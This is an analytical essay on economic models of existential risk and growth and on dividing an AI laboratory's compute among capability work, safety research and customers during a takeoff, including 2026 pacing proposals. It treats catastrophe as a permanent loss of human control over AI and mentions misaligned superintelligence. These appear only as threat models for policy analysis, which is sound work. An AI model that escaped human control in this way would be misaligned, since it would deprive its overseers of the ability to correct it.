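In Jones's 2016 model of research, death happens to individuals, and lifesaving goods can postpone it. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Existential risk and growth* (2020) extended the model to catastrophes that would end civilisation and that growth helps to cause.

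His 2019 draft sets out the equations. Let $A$ be the stock of consumption technologies and $B$ the stock of safety technologies, with $S_a$ and $S_b$ scientists working on them. Then

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = S_a^{\lambda}A^{\varphi}, \qquad \frac{dB}{dt} = S_b^{\lambda}B^{\varphi}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is at most 1, because adding scientists may bring diminishing returns, and $\varphi$ measures how much existing ideas help people find new ones. Workers use the technologies to produce total consumption $C$ and total safety $H$, which set the hazard:

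$$\delta = \bar\delta\, C^{\varepsilon} H^{-\beta}.$$

A 1 percent rise in consumption raises the hazard by about $\varepsilon$ percent, and a 1 percent rise in safety lowers it by about $\beta$ percent. If both grow at the same rate, the hazard rises whenever $\varepsilon$ exceeds $\beta$. Aschenbrenner thinks $\varepsilon$ probably does exceed $\beta$, because existential risk seems to have grown over the past century even though the share of output spent on safety has apparently grown too.

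Humanity survives in the long run with probability $e^{-X}$, where $X$ is the hazard added up over all future time. This is above zero only if the hazard falls towards zero fast enough. When $\varepsilon$ exceeds $\beta$, a society that never changes its division of scientists and workers is doomed. A planner who moves people towards safety as society grows richer can save it under two conditions:

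$$\gamma > 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\varepsilon-\beta}{\beta} < R.$$

$R$ is the long-run return to research, the growth in output per person that each percentage point of population growth makes possible. If $\gamma$ is 1 or less, the planner still moves people to safety, but too slowly to keep the total risk finite. If the second condition fails, the hazard keeps growing even when nearly everyone works on safety.

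Aschenbrenner's illustrative values are $\varepsilon = 0.4$, $\beta = 0.3$ and $\gamma = 1.5$, with the population growing by 1 percent a year. This example also sets $R$ to 2, the top of the range he considers plausible. With fixed shares, consumption per person grows by 2 percent a year, and the hazard grows by 0.3 percent a year, doubling about every 230 years. With the planner's shares, consumption growth eventually settles at about 0.56 percent a year, and the hazard halves about every 250 years.

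A dangerous period comes before that. While people are poor, they put nearly all their effort into consumption, and the hazard rises. It keeps rising for some time after the shift to safety begins, then peaks and falls. In Aschenbrenner's simulation, workers move into safety first and scientists only later. The hazard's path resembles the environmental Kuznets curve, on which pollution rises and then falls as a country gets richer. Faster growth while the hazard is rising increases risk at first, but it improves humanity's chances overall because the safe period arrives sooner.

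### When standing still is dangerous

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, rebuilt the model to examine this last claim. They separate two kinds of risk. State risk builds up for as long as the world stays at a dangerous level of technology, as the risk of nuclear war does while countries keep large arsenals. Transition risk comes from making progress, for example from running a new kind of experiment. (Gan applies the same distinction inside a single laboratory.)

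Suppose a civilisation has to spend 50 years at each of three levels of technology before it is safe, and the annual hazards are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1 percent. The hazard adds up to 0.25 over the 150 years, so the civilisation's probability of survival is $e^{-0.25}$, or 78 percent. If all its technologies advance twice as fast, it spends half as long at each level and its probability of survival rises to 88 percent. But for people alive during the first 50 years, the risk of a catastrophe in that period rises from about 5 percent to almost 10.

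When the risk comes from transitions, the effect of faster progress on total risk depends on how the hazard responds to speed. If the hazard is proportional to the speed of progress raised to the power $\zeta$, making all progress $m$ times as fast multiplies the total risk by $m^{\zeta-1}$.

| How the hazard responds to speed | Survival at normal speed | Survival at double speed |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all (state risk, $\zeta=0$) | 78% | 88% |
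| In proportion ($\zeta=1$) | 78% | 78% |
| With its square ($\zeta=2$) | 78% | 61% |

In the middle row, each discovery carries a fixed risk regardless of when it is made. Stopping research permanently would prevent later discoveries, while slowing it would only postpone them.

The real world probably has both kinds of risk. Suppose that at normal speed state risk contributes 0.16 to the total and transition risk with $\zeta=2$ contributes 0.09. At $m$ times that speed, the total is

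$$X = \frac{0.16}{m} + 0.09\,m,$$

which is lowest when progress is a third faster than normal. Doubling the speed is slightly worse than leaving it alone, and halving it is much worse. A later version of the paper, dated December 2025, concludes that the safest growth rate is typically positive and may easily be high. According to a passage from it that 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes, a transition hazard that rises more than proportionally with speed can make the safest rate finite, but any state risk at all keeps it above zero.

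The 2024 version also includes a planner, who chooses the fraction $x$ of potential consumption that people keep:

$$\delta = \bar\delta A^{\alpha}x^{\beta}, \qquad \beta > \alpha > 0, \quad \beta > 1.$$

Technology $A$ now grows at a fixed rate, and people can offset its dangers only by consuming less than they could. At first the planner gives up no consumption, and the hazard rises with technology. Later, people are rich enough that the planner gives up a growing share of potential consumption, and the hazard falls. As before, long-run survival is possible only if $\gamma$ exceeds 1.

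In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, the hazard is 0.1 percent a year today, technology grows by 2 percent a year, and risk peaks about 25 years from now. Humanity survives from here with a probability of about 65 percent. Now suppose technology jumps ten years ahead overnight. The world skips a decade of risk:

$$\Delta X = -0.001\int_0^{10}e^{0.02t}\,dt \approx -0.011.$$

This raises the probability of survival by about 0.7 percentage points, a modest gain for a permanent 22 percent increase in what the world can produce.

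A planner also changes the result for transition risk. With the same values of $\beta$ and $\gamma$, a brief acceleration after the planner has begun making sacrifices lowers total risk if $\zeta$ is below 5. If nobody responds, $\zeta$ must be below 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that this relies on safety measures that protect against many experiments at once, such as monitoring wastewater for new diseases, rather than protective equipment that every laboratory has to buy.

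### When to stop AI progress

Jones reached a more cautious conclusion by assuming that standing still is safe. *The AI Dilemma*, published in its final form in 2024, supposes that AI raises consumption by a rate $g$ for every year people use it, and that each year also carries a probability $\delta$ of killing everyone. After $T$ years, expected utility is proportional to

$$e^{-\delta T}\,u(c_0e^{gT}).$$

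One more year is worth the risk as long as $g\,u'(c)\,c$ exceeds $\delta\,u(c)$. People should therefore stop when

$$v(c) = \frac{g}{\delta}.$$

The 2023 working paper gives results for 10 percent growth and a 1 percent annual risk. These put $g/\delta$ at 10.

| $\gamma$ | Years of AI-driven growth before stopping | Consumption at the end, relative to today | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
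| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

If the annual risk is 2 percent, people should stop at once in all three cases, because $v$ is already above 5. When $\gamma$ is 2, richer people should accept less risk. In exchange for 10 percent growth, an average American should accept an annual risk of up to 1.7 percent. Someone with half that consumption should accept up to 4 percent, and someone with twice that consumption should accept less than 0.8 percent.

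If $\gamma$ is 2, today's utility is 6 and no amount of consumption can raise it above 7, so even infinite consumption doesn't justify a one-time risk of more than one in seven. Better health can justify a larger risk, because extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra consumption does. In Jones's 2025 slides, the acceptable one-time risk is 2 percent or less when $\gamma$ is 2 or 3, but about 25 percent if AI would also halve death rates, even when $\gamma$ is 3.

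### How much to spend against AI risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones assumes that people will develop AI. He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. American agencies value a life at roughly $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. Spread over two decades, this amount is about 5 percent of GDP a year, provided the spending removes the whole risk.

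His model allows for money that works less well. Let $r_0$ be the risk without any spending, $p$ the share of it that money can remove, and $\xi$ the fraction of that removable risk which a full year's GDP would eliminate. If society spends a share $s$ of GDP for $T$ years, the remaining risk is

$$r = r_0\left[(1-p) + p\,(1-\xi)^{Ts}\right].$$

In Jones's March 2025 draft, the best share is 15.8 percent of GDP a year with $\gamma$ at 2, a discount factor of 0.99 a year and the baseline values below. The last column shows the best share when one assumption changes.

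| Assumption | Baseline | Alternative | Best share with the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk without spending ($r_0$) | 1% | 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Share that money can remove ($p$) | 50% | 20% | 5.9% |
| Part of it that a year's GDP eliminates ($\xi$) | 50% | 20% | 7.2% |
| Years until the risk arrives ($T$) | 10 | 20 | 10.2% |
| Future people counted | none | as many as are alive now | 29.5% |

Jones also drew the uncertain values at random 10 million times. The best share averaged 8.1 percent, though it was zero in a third of the draws.

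These shares are too high for the risks he assumes. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person and cut the risk of death by a third of a percentage point, a reduction worth only $33,000 if a life is valued at $10 million. The draft appears to compare the benefit of ten years' spending with the cost of one. If all ten years' costs are included, the first dollar spent returns about 42 cents in the baseline case, so the best share is zero.

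Large spending is still justified if the risk is higher. With the cost corrected, the best share is 8.3 percent of GDP for a 5 percent risk and 15.8 percent for a 10 percent risk. Jones cites a survey in which AI researchers' median estimate of the existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. Counting one future generation raises the best share for a 1 percent risk from zero to about 2.7 percent of GDP. The published chapter still concludes that at least 1 percent is justified in most scenarios, even without counting future generations.

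The formula also assumes that the first million dollars removes risk only slightly more efficiently than the next billion, but in a neglected field the first projects may be much more efficient than later ones. Suppose spending 0.1 percent of GDP a year for ten years cut a 1 percent risk by a twentieth. The spending would cost about $850 per person, and the reduction in risk would be worth $5,000 per person. The newspaper DT Next put actual spending at 0.03 percent of what Jones said could be justified. When spending is that low, the return on the first projects matters far more than how much risk a whole year's GDP could remove.

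### A planner who doesn't exist

All these results assume a planner who weighs the costs and benefits for everybody. In practice, a country that makes AI or biotechnology safer pays the full cost but shares the benefit with the rest of the world. If the world were divided into ten equal countries that each counted only their own tenth of the benefit, each would wait until $v$ reached 100 to buy the safety measure that was worth buying once $v$ reached 10. If $\gamma$ is 2 and consumption grows by 2 percent a year, the planner would act after 23 years and the countries after 133, with the hazard rising in the meantime.

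Rivalry could delay action even longer. A commenter in a 2019 forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's draft argued that fear of conquest can drive spending on dangerous technology no matter how rich people become. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could reduce or reverse the benefit of faster growth, but think the policy failure would have to be severe and lasting to do so.

AI may also leave too little time for wealth to change what people want. At 2 percent growth, consumption takes 35 years to double, but in Gan's central scenario the takeoff lasts 18 months. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, add that an AI's values could become fixed before people realise how dangerous growth is, and people might then never take the precautions the models predict.

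The philosopher David Thorstad made a different objection, according to a summary of his paper *High risk, low reward*. Aschenbrenner's 2020 model ties risk to consumption, but the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology itself, so consuming less might not reduce them. The newer model partly answers this objection because its hazard depends directly on technology. But it still assumes that people can make any technology safe enough by giving up enough consumption, which may not be true of a superintelligent AI that nobody knows how to align.

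### Two numbers that decide the outcome

Survival in these models depends on whether $\gamma$ is above 1. Aschenbrenner cites studies of asset prices and labour supply that suggest it is. But Trammell, in *Utility Growth and the VSL*, argues that we can't infer how fast utility grows from how people save and take financial risks. New products may change how much utility a given amount of consumption provides, and two histories with very different growth in utility can produce identical financial behaviour. Choices that put people's lives at risk are more informative, but they too show only what people at a particular time would pay.

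The return to research matters just as much. Under Aschenbrenner's illustrative values, if the hazard is 0.1 percent a year when its final decline begins and $R$ is 2, humanity has about a 70 percent chance of surviving from then on. If $R$ is 0.5, the bottom of the plausible range, the hazard falls only a tenth as fast and the chance is about 3 percent. With slightly less favourable values of $\varepsilon$ and $\beta$, it drops to zero. Aschenbrenner considers this hopeless case surprisingly possible, partly because recent evidence suggests that research returns diminish quickly, but he sets it aside because no intervention would help.

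### Speed without direction

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's conclusions about growth apply to accelerations that bring every technology forward together. They give a counterexample in which safety improves with the calendar, whatever happens to technology. With an invented scale factor of 0.1, let the hazard be

$$\delta_t = 0.1\,A_t\,(1+t)^{-2}.$$

If $A_t$ grows as $(1+t)^{0.5}$, the total risk is 0.2 and civilisation has an 82 percent chance of surviving. If it grows as $(1+t)^{1.5}$, the total risk is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. Alignment research would fit this example if, as Soares argues, it needs a long period of work that extra people and money can't shorten. Accelerating AI along with everything else would then take away time that alignment needs.

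A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* suggested flattening the risk curve by spending a larger share on safety while growth continues as before. In Aschenbrenner's simulation, about 95 percent of workers produce consumption today. Under his hazard function, moving 1 percent of all workers from consumption to safety would raise safety output by a fifth, lower consumption by about 1 percent and cut the hazard by nearly 6 percent. Growing both sectors by 1 percent would raise the hazard by 0.1 percent.

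### What a donor or a government can use

For a donor, this comparison favours funding safety directly over promoting growth in general. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, bringing all technology forward by one year helps survival about as much as cutting the hazard by a tenth for a decade. No donor can pay for the permanent 2 percent rise in the world's productive capacity that the faster technology requires. Cutting the hazard by that much is also very ambitious, but a donor can at least pay for part of it.

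A government has more influence over growth, and the models give it a reason to avoid broad, permanent stagnation if the world already faces state risk. They don't justify leaving dangerous technologies unregulated. Trammell and Aschenbrenner stress that growth lowers risk largely by bringing strict regulation sooner. Jones ends his 2025 paper by asking whether governments should tax AI chips and spend the revenue on safety research, since AI laboratories wouldn't bear all the harm from the risks they create.

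The models offer much less help with choosing a project. They assign every scientist to consumption or to safety and have no term for capability spillover. One can add it to Aschenbrenner's hazard function: a project that raises total safety by $h$ percent and total consumption by $k$ percent lowers the hazard only if

$$\frac{h}{k} > \frac{\varepsilon}{\beta}.$$

With his illustrative values, the threshold is 1.33. This ratio test resembles Gooen and Shovelain's, but it measures changes as proportions of society's existing safety and consumption instead of the research still to be done. To apply it to an interpretability paper, a funder would need to know how much the paper adds to the world's total safety and consumption. These are the same unknowns as before, but measured against the whole economy, where a single paper's effect is too small to detect.

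## Dividing a laboratory's compute during a takeoff

A single project is too small to show up in a model of the whole economy, but inside an AI laboratory it uses a measurable number of chips. How laboratories should divide their chips became a policy question in July 2026, when more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Many worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, as Stan reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026). The signatories warned that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. They wrote that competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing frontier AI, but didn't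 say what pace they wanted or how to enforce it.

### Minimum shares, caps and waiting periods

Detailed proposals followed within days. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, suggests in *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) that the government require each company to devote minimum shares of its compute to particular uses. For example, a company might have to use at least 70 percent to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research that it publishes, leaving at most 5 percent for capability research.

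The publication rule exists because inspectors would struggle to tell safety research from capability research. Most projects contain some of both, and the company knows far more about them than any inspector does. Auditors would instead mostly check whether the company had published its code and results. A company that used these chips for capability research would bear the whole cost but share the benefit with all its competitors, so it would have little reason to try.

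Under the rule, companies may keep their most advanced code out of safety experiments to avoid revealing it, which would make the experiments less relevant to the systems that matter. The AI Futures Project would therefore allow some exceptions, such as for code that reveals a model's design. It would also start with a minimum of about 5 percent, low enough to do little harm even if companies effectively used it all for capabilities. Publication also worsens any remaining spillover, since every developer can use it.

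The share of compute that goes to customers also has loopholes. A laboratory could sell compute to an outside firm that uses it to generate training data and sends the data back, or it could train new models on its customers' conversations. The AI Futures Project proposes that companies agree to do neither.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, would have the government first identify which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks, and set thresholds. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff from that research to serving customers, building applications, or research that makes further automation safer. Even with this pacing, capabilities might improve much faster than they do today.

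In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, calls on companies to slow capability gains and spend the time on alignment. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he rejected a full pause but proposed limiting how fast AI builds better AI by making companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much stronger model to improve later ones. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, assuming the rule took effect in January 2027 and covered every improvement to a model.

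Dean and Larsen would limit capability research directly. They roughly estimate that capping it at 15 percent of compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026) rates caps as about as good as waiting periods before deployment, or slightly better. Caps slow progress immediately, while waiting periods help later, so ideally governments would use both.

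Caps on capability research and minimum shares for safety research treat mixed projects in opposite ways. Dean and Larsen count any work that helps capabilities as capability research, even if it also helps safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would also rather count some harmless work as capability research than let capability research go uncounted. Under the AI Futures Project's minimum, the same project would count as safety research as long as the company published it. If an interpretability team's tools also sped up training, its work would use up part of the company's allowance under a cap, but published work would help the company comply with a minimum.

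None of these proposals settles whether a laboratory should take extra safety compute from customers or from capability research, or when it should use that compute. Gan set out to answer these questions in November 2026.

### A laboratory with three uses for its chips

Gan's model covers a takeoff, the period in which AI does most AI research and capability rises fast. The takeoff begins when AI can fully automate coding and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. If nobody intervenes, the laboratory puts 50 percent of its compute into capability research, 5 percent into safety research and 45 percent into serving customers, and the takeoff lasts 18 months. Gan calls this full speed. The laboratory's stock of chips doubles every six months.

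Write $x$, $s$ and $i$ for the shares of capability research, safety research and customers, and $K$ for the stock of chips. Capability $F$ rises from 0 at the start of the takeoff to 1 at the end:

$$x+s+i=1, \qquad \frac{dF}{dt} = \phi(F)\sqrt{xK}.$$

The pace of capability research is proportional to the square root of its compute, so halving the compute reduces the pace to 71 percent. The factor $\phi(F)$, which represents how much AI helps research, grows tenfold over the takeoff.

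Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge $S$, which reduces the hazard $\lambda$:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \sigma\,y(s), \qquad \lambda = \left[h(F) + k(F)\frac{dF}{dt}\right]e^{-S}.$$

Here $y(s)$ is the learning rate introduced earlier, half of which needs no dedicated compute, and $\sigma$ is 0.086 per month. The term $h(F)$ is the state risk at each level of capability, and $k(F)$ is the transition risk for each unit of capability gained. Knowledge reduces both risks by the same proportion, and at the original safety share, knowledge halves the hazard from any given level of capability about every eight months.

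Gan defines catastrophe as a permanent loss of human control over AI and calculates its probability as $1-e^{-H}$, where $H$ is the total hazard over the takeoff. At full speed, $H$ is 1.39, which gives a probability of 75 percent.

A regulator changes the shares to minimize this probability within two limits. The service budget caps what customers lose. Gan values their services by the square root of the compute they get, adjusted for model quality. In his main case, customers can lose 11.5 percent of the value they would have received during the takeoff, or roughly two months of average service. The other limit, a deadline, prevents any level of capability from arriving more than 12 months late and represents a rival who would otherwise catch up.

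### How much delay a smaller research share causes

Suppose the regulator halves the share of compute for capability research, from 50 to 25 percent, which slows that research to 71 percent of its old pace. The delay to an 18-month takeoff is much shorter than the 7.5 months that this slowdown alone would add, because the slower laboratory has more chips by the time it reaches each later stage.

The stock of chips doubles every six months, so its square root doubles every twelve. The research effort that the laboratory has accumulated by month $T$ is then proportional to $2^{T/12}-1$. At full speed it finishes at month 18 with

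$$2^{18/12}-1 \approx 1.83.$$

The laboratory has to accumulate the same total whatever its speed, because $\phi$ depends only on the level it has reached. With half the compute it gathers effort at $1/\sqrt2$ of the old rate, so it finishes when

$$\frac{2^{T/12}-1}{\sqrt2} = 1.83, \qquad 2^{T/12} \approx 3.59, \qquad T \approx 22.1.$$

Halving capability research therefore delays completion by 4.1 months.

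The same formula roughly estimates the effect of the AI Futures Project's minimum shares. The project proposes leaving 5 percent of compute for capability research and assumes that spillover from the safety research is worth another 5 percent. With 10 percent in total, Gan's laboratory would finish at month 28, a delay of ten months but still just within his deadline. With no spillover, it would finish at month 33 and miss the deadline by three months.

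### Spending on safety early

The simplest way to pay for more safety research without any delay is to take compute from customers. If their share falls from 45 to 35.2 percent, they lose

$$1-\sqrt{\frac{35.2}{45}} \approx 11.5\%$$

of their services, which is the whole budget. Safety's share rises to 14.8 percent and the laboratory learns 36 percent faster. Total hazard falls from 1.39 to 0.86, and the probability of catastrophe drops from 75 to 57.7 percent.

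Customers can lose the same amount of service in exchange for a considerably larger benefit if most of the safety spending comes early.

| Rule, with capability research kept at 50 percent | Safety's share of compute | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 5% throughout | 75.0% |
| Constant share | 14.8% throughout | 57.7% |
| Two stages | 25.8% until $F=0.3$, then 5% | 52.1% |
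| Twelve stages | more than a third at first, down to 5% at $F=0.5$ | 51.0% |

Alignment knowledge protects people from the time it is gained until the end of the takeoff, so knowledge gained in the last month helps little. Using compute for alignment early also takes less away from customers, because the laboratory has fewer chips then and its models are weaker. Most of the improvement comes from the single switch in the two-stage rule, so a regulator who can't adjust the shares often could still get most of the benefit.

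"Early" here refers to capability, and the early stage covers most of the takeoff in calendar time. At full speed the laboratory reaches $F=0.3$ after about 12 months and $F=0.5$ after about 15. Under the two-stage rule, it therefore devotes a quarter of all compute to safety for a year, then 5 percent for the final six months, when 70 percent of the capability gain occurs.

A regulator would find that rule hard to defend in public, and it depends partly on an odd feature of the model. The rate of safety learning depends only on the share of chips given to safety. By month 18 the laboratory has eight times as many chips as at the start, but giving 5 percent of them to safety produces no more knowledge per month than before. Gan acknowledges that the growth in compute would no longer be a reason for devoting compute to safety early if safety progress depended on the square root of the number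 of chips used. Early knowledge would still protect people for longer.

Gan's advice is the opposite of the result in the growth models, where a planner moves people into safety as society gets richer. Part of the difference comes from the service budget, which gives a unit of service the same weight at every date, however well served customers already are, whereas the growth models give extra consumption less weight as consumption rises. Gan's takeoff also ends, after which safety knowledge has no further use.

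If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, the twelve-stage rule reduces it to about 14 percent. If the chance is 5 percent, the rule reduces it to 2.6 percent. So the rule roughly halves the risk when it is small, and reduces it by a smaller proportion when catastrophe is likely.

### Customers or capability research

Taking compute from capability research gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each level of capability arrives, but it also keeps the laboratory at each dangerous level for longer. In Gan's main case, the extra learning time matters more. A percentage point of compute moved to safety removes 25 percent more hazard if it comes from capability research than if it comes from serving customers.

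But slowing capability research also hurts customers, who get better models later and wait longer for the end of the takeoff, when the laboratory no longer needs half its chips for capability research. The harm from that longer wait depends on whether the freed chips can serve customers, since chips designed for training might be poorly suited to running models for millions of users. The table shows the effect of moving one more percentage point of compute to safety, starting from the constant rule, under which safety gets 14.8 percent.

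| Source of the extra point | Fall in total hazard | Loss of services | Fall in hazard per 1% of services lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.033 | 1.3% | 0.026 |
| Capability research, if customers can use all the freed chips | 0.041 | 2.1% | 0.019 |
| Capability research, if customers can use none of them | 0.041 | 1.2% | 0.035 |

Taking compute from customers loses less value than taking it from capability research if customers can use all the freed chips after the takeoff, and more if they can use none. The losses are equal when customers can use 63.5 percent of the laboratory's chips after the takeoff, which Gan calls the funding threshold. If customers can use more than that, finishing the takeoff is so valuable to them that they should give up compute now to avoid a delay. If they can use less, they don't lose much by waiting, and some of the compute should come from capability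 research as well.

The threshold depends heavily on several of Gan's assumptions. Safety research keeps its original share of the chips after the takeoff, 5 percent in most of these cases, so customers can get at most about 95 percent. When the threshold is higher than that, taking compute from capability research sacrifices less, however much customers can use.

| Change from the main case | Funding threshold | Reason |
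|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | |
| Capability research starts with 65% of compute | 97.4% | losing one point out of 65 causes little delay |
| Capability research starts with 35% of compute | 46.6% | losing one point out of 35 causes more delay |
| Pace is proportional to research compute | 41.1% | every cut causes more delay |
| 90% of safety learning needs no dedicated compute | 116.0% | time helps more than extra chips |
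| Safety research is a tenth as productive | 38.2% | extra time brings little knowledge and more exposure |
| Services grow with the fourth root of compute | 239.9% | customers lose more from each cut |

The length of the takeoff hardly changes the threshold, which stays between about 60 and 64 percent whether the takeoff lasts 9, 18 or 36 months.

The starting share of capability research is the easiest of these to compare with real laboratories. When it is above 64 percent, Gan's rule always favours taking compute from capability research. Anthropic's lower bound for the first half of 2026 is 73 percent, so Gan concludes that extra safety compute at Anthropic should come from slowing capability work. That conclusion seems a little strong, because the bound covers more than research and the 2025 bound was below the threshold, at 62 percent.

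He also cites Anthropic's statements in its filing that demand for its compute has historically exceeded capacity and that it is primarily a research laboratory. He infers that the company already sells less service than customers want to buy, and so values using compute for research more than the money it could earn by selling that compute. If so, taking more compute from customers would further limit people who already can't buy as much as they want.

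### Why a larger budget changes the answer

The main case has a budget that lets customers lose 11.5 percent of their services. If society is willing to give up more, capability research should bear a larger share of the loss, because losing a unit of compute hurts customers more when they have less left. Under the constant rule, customers keep 35.2 percent of compute with the main budget but only 4.3 percent with a budget of 69.1 percent, at which point a percentage point of compute is worth almost three times as much to them. The harm from slowing capability research doesn't grow in the same way.

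Once the budget passes 30.2 percent, the threshold rises above 95 percent and cutting capability research requires a smaller sacrifice in every case. With a budget of 69.1 percent, the best twelve-stage rule that Gan found using only customers' compute leaves a 30 percent chance of catastrophe. Letting the regulator also cut capability research lowers that chance to 21 percent if customers can use all the freed chips and 14.5 percent if they can use none.

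With the main budget, however, also cutting capability research improves the best twelve-stage rule by less than one percentage point. So a regulator who expects only modest sacrifices from customers can leave capability research alone and focus on spending the safety compute early. The case for slowing capability research is stronger if people are willing to give up a lot for safety or if most of the compute goes to research at the start.

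### Committing before anyone has measured spillover

A regulator may have to set the shares before anyone knows how well safety research works. Gan represents this uncertainty with 13 versions of the model. They differ in how productive safety research is, how well its results carry over to stronger models, whether having more chips speeds it up, whether it also advances capabilities, and whether danger continues after the takeoff. The regulator has to commit to one set of constant shares that stays within the limits in all 13. Gan chooses the set whose worst result is closest to what a regulator who knew which version was correct could have achieved.

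In the ten versions without spillover, an uninformed regulator does almost as well as an informed one. With the main budget, the fixed rule is never more than 0.15 percentage points worse than the informed choice. Customers' losses in these versions depend only on the shares, so the regulator knows in advance which rules fit the budget. The best of those rules is much the same whether safety research is weak or strong.

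When safety compute also advances capabilities, the takeoff ends sooner and customers lose less than the regulator had planned for. A regulator who knew about this spillover would have used the difference for more safety research. Spillover raises the worst loss to 5.9 percentage points, if customers can use all the freed chips. Learning whether spillover exists would eliminate that loss, but learning whether safety research is weak wouldn't reduce it.

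Spillover from safety research into capabilities counts directly against a project in the ratio models, but here it also frees part of the compute budget. A regulator who sees capabilities advancing ahead of schedule can raise safety's share. That requires someone to measure how much of the progress came from safety research, which no company currently reports. Reviewing the shares during the takeoff would also help, but Gan's fixed rules don't allow it.

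### What Gan proves and what he assumes

Gan proves some of these results from his equations. Given his assumptions about how research and services respond to compute, he shows that a funding threshold exists and derives a formula for it. He also proves that safety compute should fall relative to customers' compute over the takeoff, as long as safety research doesn't become much more productive. A larger budget must eventually favour capability research if slowing that research keeps removing at least some fixed fraction of the hazard that taking compute from customers would remove.

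The percentages depend on several further assumptions. The 75 percent risk and the 18 months come from the AI Futures Project, which offered them "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about the speed of a takeoff and the difficulty of alignment. The group also guessed that a good system of risk assessment could reduce the risk to about 40 percent. Gan treats this guess as if it described a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff, and he sets the productivity of safety research to match. Safety research therefore works well in his model largely because he assumed it would. If it were less than about a sixth as productive as he assumes, slowing capability research would remove less hazard than taking compute from customers.

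The starting shares and the form of the hazard are also assumptions. Gan's computer search covered only a limited set of rules, so better ones may exist. The funding threshold is less sensitive than the risk figures to assumptions about the hazard. It stays at 63.5 percent whether the risk at full speed is 75, 25 or 5 percent, and ranges only from about 62 to 65 percent when Gan constructs the hazard in other ways.

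The model also assumes that danger ends with the takeoff, for instance because an AI that is still under control helps to align its successors. Letting danger continue raises the funding threshold only slightly, to 66.2 percent at most, but it can greatly increase the estimated risk. Among the 13 versions, the one where danger continues has a 99 percent chance of catastrophe under the fixed rule.

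Finally, the regulator in the model controls a single laboratory, which has no aims of its own and no rivals that respond. If three laboratories each caused a third of the hazard and only one followed the twelve-stage rule, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 percent to about 69 percent, compared with 51 percent if all three followed it.

### Whether constant shares buy time at the wrong stage

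The AI Futures Project itself sees minimum shares as second best, because a constant share gains most of its extra time while AI is still relatively weak. It would rather the slowdown came late in the takeoff, when going too fast is more dangerous and stronger AI systems could help with alignment and governance.

Gan's equations support the claim about timing. At full speed, the laboratory needs 15.1 months for the first half of the capability range and 2.9 months for the second. Halving capability research lengthens these periods to 18.8 and 3.3 months. All but about 11 days of the 4.1 months gained come in the first half, though three quarters of the full-speed hazard comes in the second.

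In Gan's model, the early months are still useful because safety research produces as much knowledge per month with weak AI as with strong AI. A delay at the start also postpones every later level and adds exposure only while the hazard is low. With a budget of 34.5 percent and customers able to use all the freed chips, his best rule slows capability research most at the start and returns it to full strength by $F=0.15$.

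The disagreement is therefore mainly about how much more alignment researchers can learn once they have stronger AI to study and work with. Amodei thinks the difference is huge. He compares slowing down in 2023 to address alignment risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, whereas he finds today's models an almost endless source of insight. Gan calculates that a laboratory should raise safety's share of compute relative to customers' during the takeoff only if safety research becomes more than about three times as productive. His model already assumes that AI makes capability research ten times as fast. If AI sped up safety research nearly as much, the case for devoting compute to safety early would be considerably weaker, though the productivity gain might still come too late to outweigh the protection that early knowledge gives.

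The AI Futures Project would eventually like to replace minimum shares with a ceiling on risk, so that companies slow down at the right moment. Independent assessors would estimate each company's risk of causing a catastrophe, and the government might require it to stay below an average of about 1 percent a month. Three companies at that ceiling would have a 42 percent chance of causing a catastrophe over 18 months, close to the 40 percent that the group thought achievable. If the rule stretched the takeoff to 30 months, however, the same ceiling would allow a risk of about 60 percent. A ceiling on total risk over the takeoff would avoid this problem, but assessors would have to forecast the danger from models that nobody has built yet.

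By the end of November the group's blog had published an argument against relying on such assessments for now. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, compares the plan to driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge, when the brakes may work less well than the driver expects. Nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a model capable of great harm is safe, and companies under pressure could end up carrying on as before with official approval. Thieves could also steal a dangerous model before its developer had decided whether to release it. As a stopgap, Westover would restrict how much compute companies use for AI research, possibly to zero, or stop them from using models less than six months old for it.

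## Rival and self-interested developers: how others respond to safety work

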